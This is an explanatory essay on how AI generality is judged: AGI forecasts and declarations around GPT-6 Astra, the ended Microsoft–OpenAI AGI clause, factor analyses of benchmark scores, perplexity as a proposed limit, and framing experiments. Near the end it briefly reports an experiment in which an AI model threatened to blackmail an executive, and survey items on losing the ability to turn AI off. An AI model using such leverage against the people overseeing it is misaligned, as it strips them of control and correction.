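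Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to reduce the bias by collecting as many dated forecasts of human-level AI as they could find. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) reports that over a third of the forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This is better evidence of habitual optimism than Simon's talk, though it also includes only people who were willing to name a date.

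A few selected cases can still refute a universal claim. Deep Blue alone disproves Hofstadter's view that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. The cases can also suggest that systems with one ability now tend to have others. Specialised systems won at chess and Go and learned to drive, whereas language models with many other abilities solved the Winograd schemas, the ARC puzzles and the mathematics. But these are only six cases, chosen for their fame, and confirming the pattern would require comparing many systems' scores on many tasks.

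### The AI effect

After each success, many people decided that the task hadn't needed intelligence after all, a habit known as the AI effect. Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, including chess, Go and chatbots.

After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, a year before it won a match, Hofstadter himself told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

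Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind, even though doing so could look like moving the goalposts. He had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence, but the machine played superbly and could do nothing else. This showed that the sign was unreliable for machines, though it could still be a good one in people. For the same reason, it is consistent to be impressed by a child who does long division but not by a calculator.

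The designers of the Winograd schemas had similar grounds. They could point to particular clues that let a program succeed without common sense, and anyone could remove those clues and test the program again. Critics are correcting a poor test if they can name something the test was meant to guarantee and show that the system lacks it.

By contrast, someone who says that the Riemann proof can't have taken any insight, simply because a machine found it, is being evasive. They have no evidence about the proof and have changed the meaning of "insight" so that no machine could have any. It also counts against a critic if they never admit that the system did something they had thought impossible, or if their new test is one that most people would fail.

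Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess was about the programs of 1965, so his defenders can fairly say that later programs don't refute it. That defence doesn't cover his phrase "a matter of principle", which applies to later programs too.

ARC Prize openly says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does, and that they measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Updating the benchmarks helps researchers, who learn most from tasks that machines can't yet do. But people chose these tasks partly because machines failed at them, so a low score on a new version is weak evidence of how far AI has to go overall. For example, the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 could already write software.

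The meaning of "AGI" has changed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term for what he would call superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. By that standard, AGI existed about three years before the announcements of September 2026.

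### The AGI era

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Huang had already declared this once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

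In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls AGI "almost this blurry thing" and says OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold for AGI.

That is a sensible way to talk about a vague word, but "AGI" is also ambiguous. Agüera y Arcas's and ARC Prize's thresholds for it are years apart, and no single range of models covers both.

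A week after the release, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

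Nobody had tried Astra on many of these. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had to fall back on evidence from earlier GPT models. Where there were results, they were uneven:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
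| AutomationBench | Automating business tasks | 41.4% |

Percentages on these benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. The low scores are still a problem for anyone who thinks AGI must be able to do most paid work, but they hardly matter to someone who only requires it to learn unfamiliar games as well as people do.

The AGI Society also cautions against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. "OpenAI's AI" can mean either system, and crediting a single system with everything OpenAI's models have done would make it seem more general than any of them is.

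Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

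Marcus and Brundage agreed on those tasks at the end of 2024, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra. Forrester's objection that the tasks are too hard is stronger. One of them is to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which almost no one with general intelligence does. A system that completed eight of the tasks would deserve to be called AGI, but completing three might be enough.

### The AGI clause

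For several years, calling a system AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. Its partnership with OpenAI, which began in 2019, covered only technology developed before AGI. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work but doesn't state who measures this or how. According to OpenAI's website, the decision on whether AGI had been reached belonged to the company's own board, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

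A later agreement, which became public in December 2024, used the $100 billion test. This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a contract term, because the figure was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. In effect, OpenAI could not use a claim of AGI to end its obligations to its investors until it could pay them in full. The test still left room for argument, because it asked whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, which people can dispute long before the money arrives.

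In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel's members would still have had to choose among rival definitions of AGI, with billions of dollars depending on the choice.

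On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft that don't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

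The companies haven't said that the word was too ambiguous to use, and they had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But nobody knew how to check the old condition, and they replaced it with verifiable terms, namely dates and a sum of money.

Brockman's announcement came a little over four months later. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing, where someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, but in September 2026 Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without that step. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the announcement until the clause was removed.

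## Statistical studies of whether AI models have one ability or many

A handful of famous tests is too few to show whether AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and see how the scores vary together. If the models that do best in mathematics also do best in law and coding, a single number may describe them fairly well. If not, anyone who ranks models by "intelligence" has to say which kind they mean.

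### From a table of scores to a factor

These studies usually use factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. Researchers take a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain the pattern.

Suppose we test many models on three benchmarks, in mathematics, law and coding. We rescale the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3. We then calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Suppose all three correlations are 0.8.

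The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Since the three benchmarks are alike here, each weight is 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

So this first component accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%. The other two account for 0.2 each. In general, if k benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

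| Correlation between benchmarks | Share with 3 benchmarks | Share with 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% |

With only three benchmarks, even weak correlations produce a component with more than half the variance, which sounds more impressive than it is.

Factor analysis in the strict sense separates what the benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each:

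score = loading × factor + remainder

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. In the example, a single factor with a loading of about 0.89 on each benchmark reproduces every correlation, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. This factor accounts for 80% of the total variance and 100% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. The figures 87%, 80% and 100% are therefore all correct descriptions of the same table. Studies of AI models use different kinds of percentage, so their headline figures are often not comparable.

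### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's reply

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", which he called *g*, explained this. A quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among different tests is called a general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores, and that *g* strongly predicts how people do at school and at work.

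Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that such correlations can arise without any general ability. If a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 80, two tests will share about 64 abilities, so their scores will correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. Three such tests would give the same table as before, with the same 87% component.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that produces the pattern. Thomson could accept psychometric *g* and deny psychological *g*. Factor analysis can't show whether psychological *g* exists, because accounts with and without it predict the same correlations.

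Language models make Thomson's reply easier to believe. A bigger model trained on more text may be better at both French and chemistry because its training data includes more of each and it has more room to store what it learns, even if neither skill helps with the other.

### One large factor, and perhaps some smaller ones

Nearly every study finds that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes one of the best known, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant entries, leaving 591. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and a factor that loaded on every test accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

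Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate abilities, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They took these categories from the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues later used for their ten-part profile. But a statistical model with these separate abilities did not fit the test results acceptably. This is some evidence that human categories suit machines poorly, although the tests weren't designed to separate those abilities. Krakauer adds that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the AI models' performance "achievement" instead of "intelligence", because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

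Studies of newer models have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used data from a leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but the main results use only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the standard check supported a single factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

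Other researchers count more than one ability. Kearns describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible structures using models' answers to individual questions, and preferred one general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues used a general ability and three others.

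| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 1 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | 1 general, 6 specific |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | 1 general, 3 others |
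| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | 8 |

These results conflict less than they appear to in the last column. A large general factor can exist alongside several small ones, and the number of factors researchers report depends on how small a factor has to be before they ignore it.

### Why the counts differ

The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on its rule for keeping them. Kaiser's rule keeps any component with more variance than a single benchmark, or more than 1 on the scale of the worked example. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, scrambles the data or generates random tables of the same size, and keeps a component only if it is larger than chance would normally produce. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis discards it because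 about 65% of the scrambled tables had a larger second component. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained, which probably helps explain why they found eight factors.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since an analysis of five benchmarks cannot find eight factors. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But one test, in which the solver completes a pattern of pictured shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. It correlated at 0.87 with a version of the ARC puzzles, though only six models had both scores. In another test, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes. On the hard picture version, eleven people working from memory averaged 0.88 out of 1, while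 several models scored close to zero despite having a full record of their moves. A set of benchmarks made up mostly of text would miss this weakness.

The scale used for the scores can also affect the result. Kearns analysed 19 kinds of reasoning task and found five factors, the largest accounting for 72% of the common variance. When Kearns included model size in the analysis and also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, the dominant factor split into two, accounting for 41% and 36%. Stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference, although Kearns attributes it to the inclusion of size. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

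Models are also an unusual population to sample. Psychologists try to test people who represent a larger group, but companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on their leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so counting them separately treats related models as independent cases. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

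### Later models are better at everything

Scores on two AI benchmarks can correlate simply because newer models do better on both. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. Suppose half the models in a study date from 2023 and average 40 on two benchmarks, while the other half date from 2025 and average 80 on both. If the two scores are unrelated within each year and each has a standard deviation of 5, they still correlate at 400/425, or 0.94, across all the models.

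Release date and model size account for part of the general factor. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is so wide that the true change could be zero. Krakauer removed a time trend from five benchmarks, and the first component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns removed the effect of model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

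A substantial general factor remains in each case. The part that tracks release date also matters, because later models really are better. If developers keep improving most abilities at once, that pattern helps people forecast what AI will be able to do. As Zhu points out, it is much less help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

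Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as AI companies began to specialise. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but many scores are missing. Krakauer divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, and coding:

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
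| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The explanation is plausible. Until early 2024, companies mostly built larger models using the same methods, so all their abilities improved together. Then some companies began training models to reason at length, which helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

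But the fall to 64% rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. In a somewhat better comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods, the share fell from 92% to 77%, but parallel analysis still kept a single factor in both periods.

The tests may also have become too easy. If several models score between 89% and 92% on an exam, luck and errors in the answer key can largely determine their order, and correlations with other exams will fall even if the models haven't specialised. Krakauer recognises that a benchmark loses its value for factor analysis when the best models approach its ceiling. Zhu's data from 2026 include harder benchmarks and still show one dominant factor, which counts against a general collapse in the correlations.

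Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker than it looks, because the method largely guarantees negative correlations. Krakauer subtracted the general factor from scores on five benchmarks, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores adds up to nearly zero, and if one remainder is positive, at least one other must be negative. Five remainders with equal variance that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

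The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and primary-school arithmetic went with coding.

### Predicting scores nobody has looked at

One way to test whether a single number can summarize a model's ability is to hide some of its benchmark scores and predict them from the rest. Zhu did this for four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, predicting each from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%.

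A single number provides most of the accuracy in predicting benchmark scores, and adding more factors helps a little. The extra factors improved predictions with the statistical methods that predicted best, but made them worse with another family of methods that predicted less well. The improvement doesn't show that there is a special ability for paid work, because the extra factors also helped to predict the other benchmarks. The four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

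Krumdick and colleagues tested prediction on a much wider range of tasks. They start from a formula that psychologists use to separate ability from difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

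The formula lets researchers put models on one scale even if they were given different tests, as long as enough other results link the tests. Single-number indices of AI capability depend on this kind of link. Zhu cites one by Ho and colleagues (2025), which combines 38 benchmarks and covers 179 models. An index like this remains useful when old benchmarks become too easy, but using it means assuming that one dimension is enough.

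Krumdick and colleagues represented each model as having several abilities and allowed each question to depend on those abilities in different proportions. After a model had answered 16 carefully chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. It did better than a version that assumed a single ability. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

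Sixteen answers predicted 112 other results, which is impressive evidence that abilities occur together in language models. They could hardly do so if every task needed its own unrelated skill.

### Whether the words are too broad

These studies give some support to people who find "intelligence" a useful word. Calling one language model more intelligent than another often has a fairly definite meaning, which is that it will probably do better on most benchmarks, including ones it hasn't been tested on. In this respect "intelligent" seems to be a general word like "cat". Thomson's reply doesn't undermine this use, because a prediction can be reliable whatever causes the correlations.

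But factor analysis uses differences between models, so it can't detect an ability they all lack. If every model scores zero at storing new memories, those scores have no variance and can't affect any factor. The general factor could account for 90% of the variance in the other scores even if every model had the same serious gap. A high score on the factor therefore doesn't justify inferring competence from performance, which Brooks warns against.

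Individual rankings are also less reliable than the broad pattern. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on a leaderboard by their general factor after allowing for other influences, such as who had submitted them. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Calling one model "more intelligent" than another is reasonable only when the difference between them is large.

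Replacing "intelligence" with narrower words doesn't automatically help. Kearns explains that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as well with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks and found that some flexible statistical models still fitted well. A benchmark's name may therefore be a poor guide to what its questions have in common.

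Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, attributes part of the problem to how people build tests. Psychologists generally define a trait first and then try to show that it causes people's answers. Benchmark designers tend to collect many questions and hope that they represent the whole ability. But the name of an ability, such as "reasoning", can be as ambiguous as "intelligence". One researcher could define mathematical ability by addition and subtraction and another by multiplication and division, and their tests might rank the same models differently.

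### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

A single number appeals to policymakers because a rule needs a threshold. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

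Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new piece of it, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive pieces of text. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

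Perplexity has real advantages over an exam. Every sentence in a document supplies evidence, researchers can use new text that no model has seen, and nobody has to agree on a definition of AGI. If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a good measure of text prediction may well follow it closely. OpenAI had already published its own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which shows how well its base models predict the company's code. (Base models are those that have only learned to predict text, before any further training.)

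Perplexity still depends on several choices. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word counts as one piece, its perplexity is 16. If the model splits it into two pieces with a probability of 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the word equally well. Measuring per character would solve that problem. But a model could predict code well and poetry badly, so companies would have to agree on the text. They would also have to decide which perplexity corresponds to human ability, and on which task.

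Models with similar perplexities can also differ greatly in ability. The two versions of GPT-3 that Barak compared had perplexities of roughly 7.1 and 5.6, but the second was about ten times as accurate at subtracting three-digit numbers. A regulator who saw only the perplexities would have had little warning of this gap in accuracy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

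The first objection seems right. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one set-up than in the other. The underlying model was the same, so its score for predicting a fixed text would not have changed.

Gaming is a particular danger because a limit gives companies a reason to score badly. A company could leave the relevant kind of text out of a model's training, or measure an earlier version of the model. Outside testers with full access could catch some of this, but they would need to know how the company trained the model.

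The third objection is that an honest company that reached the limit could leave its base model as it was and spend its money on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Adding limits on particular dangerous abilities would partly address this, but companies and governments would then have to agree on which abilities to test and how to score them. Much of the appeal of using perplexity is that it avoids that argument.

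## Experiments and surveys on how wording and metaphor change beliefs

Researchers can test whether wording leads people to misjudge machines by giving two groups the same facts in different words. Benchmark scores can't test this, though they can show whether a machine's abilities tend to occur together. If people are randomly assigned to the two versions, a large enough difference in what the groups then believe can be attributed to the wording. Psychologists ran experiments like this about crime before anyone ran them about AI, and they still disagree about what they found.

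### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what to do about a real beast preying on a city, or a real virus infecting one. Everyone wanted to hunt down the beast, or to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The researchers then tested whether people would treat crime the same way when it was described as a beast or a virus.

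In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report on crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

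In further experiments, changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", still made a difference of 17 percentage points. But the words had no effect when people gave a synonym for one of them before reading a report without the metaphor, so having hunting or disease in mind wasn't enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report, though that experiment had fewer than 200 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded from these results that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

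Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up a later version of the study, in which people chose from five policies. They added a report that called crime a "problem", without a metaphor, and versions that left out phrases like "defense systems have weakened", which suit both metaphors and might reinforce them. In four experiments they found no effect of the metaphor. The last had 1,026 participants, which gave it a good chance of detecting even a small effect. In it, 53% of those who read that crime was a beast put an enforcement policy first, as did 55% of those who read that it was a virus.

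In the two experiments that asked for preferences both before and after the crime report, reading the report moved people towards enforcement, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted this policy as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in the data from the largest of the four failed replications.

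Recoding answers after seeing the results is risky, because some way of coding them will often produce an effect. A new experiment in the reply is more convincing. It offered only two answers, street patrols and education reform, so nobody could dispute how to classify them, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that the metaphor again affected which one people chose. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found an effect.

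Metaphors most likely do change beliefs, but by less than the first experiments suggested. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found that metaphors shifted political beliefs and attitudes compared with literal descriptions. The effect was larger when the metaphor ran through the whole message than when it lay in particular words. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race just by reporting who is ahead, without using phrases like "neck and neck". But that story also contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts.

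### Labels and product descriptions

In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues tested different names for decision-making software, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In two studies with about 1,000 participants in total, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The participants knew little about these systems, so it is not surprising that they relied on the label.

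When people know what a product does, they may rely less on wording that attributes human traits or mental states to it. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues showed people descriptions of invented AI products, some with this anthropomorphic wording and some without. Overall, the anthropomorphic descriptions did not make people trust the products more. In a 2025 study, calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" also had no overall effect. Both studies suggest that wording might matter for some products and not for others.

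### The same articles with and without anthropomorphic language

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch, and edited each into two versions with the same content. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

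The editors looked for verbs that people associate with human activity, such as "crafting" rather than "producing", and for sentences that make the AI the actor, such as "AI is producing content" rather than "people are using AI to produce content". They used both as often as they naturally could in the anthropomorphic versions and as little as possible in the plain versions.

The study recruited Americans without a background in computer science and gave each seven or eight pages to read. It kept only those who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 people. Of these, 718 read one of the four edited sets of articles. The other 97 read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" set. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose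 control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The study used 13 measures of opinion. When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, 12 measures, including loss of control, supported the conclusion that anthropomorphic language made no difference. The other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

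### What a Bayes factor adds

Most experiments report p-values, which can count against the claim that a treatment has no effect but can't count in favour of it. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, like the one for indicators of consciousness. For loss of control, BF₀₁ was 7.14, so the results were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at 7.14/8.14, or 88%. By convention, researchers treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. The 12 measures that favoured no effect had factors between 3.8 and 9.2, all in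 the moderate range.

To calculate the second probability, researchers have to say how large an effect they would expect if there were one. Hou and colleagues assumed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point for questions on a five-point scale. If the observed difference is close to zero, a wider curve favours the "no effect" hypothesis more, because it places more of the rival hypothesis's probability on large effects that didn't appear.

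The results depend on this assumption more than Hou and colleagues suggest. They repeated the analysis for each technology with a curve half as wide and describe the results as generally consistent. No measure switched to favouring an effect, but the number with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects of wording but much weaker evidence against small ones.

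For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive even with the original curve. The BF₀₁ was 1.94, which would raise a 50% probability of no effect to only 66%. Readers of the anthropomorphic articles about language models ended up slightly more worried than readers of the plain ones, but the small difference was in the opposite direction for recommendation systems, so the combined difference was close to zero. Both differences may well be due to chance, but the combined figure still isn't reliable evidence about chatbots alone.

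The measure about teachers came closest to showing an effect, with a p-value of 0.052 among people who read about language models. With 13 independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about half the time.

### What an alarming text changed

The Doomsday articles included a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an account of an experiment in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading these seven or eight pages in one sitting, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37).

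According to the study, the effect of these articles on beliefs about loss of control was inconclusive. This is surprising, since loss of control was one of their main subjects, but the design probably hid an effect. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones made stronger claims. One of the first questions was whether people may come to rely on AI too much for important decisions. One of the later ones was whether people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect when the claims get stronger:

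| Articles | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Comparing the groups with one another is more informative, because all five answered the same questions. Agreement fell least among people who read the Doomsday articles. The gap between this group and the one that read about recommendation systems is more than half a point on a five-point scale, which looks too large to be due to chance. The gap with the group that read about language models is smaller and less certain.

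The table also suggests that an article's subject mattered more than its wording. Agreement fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. Anthropomorphic language made a difference of about 0.12 points in one case and 0.06 in the other. This fits the crime experiments, in which reading about crime moved people towards enforcement, while the metaphor used had little or no effect.

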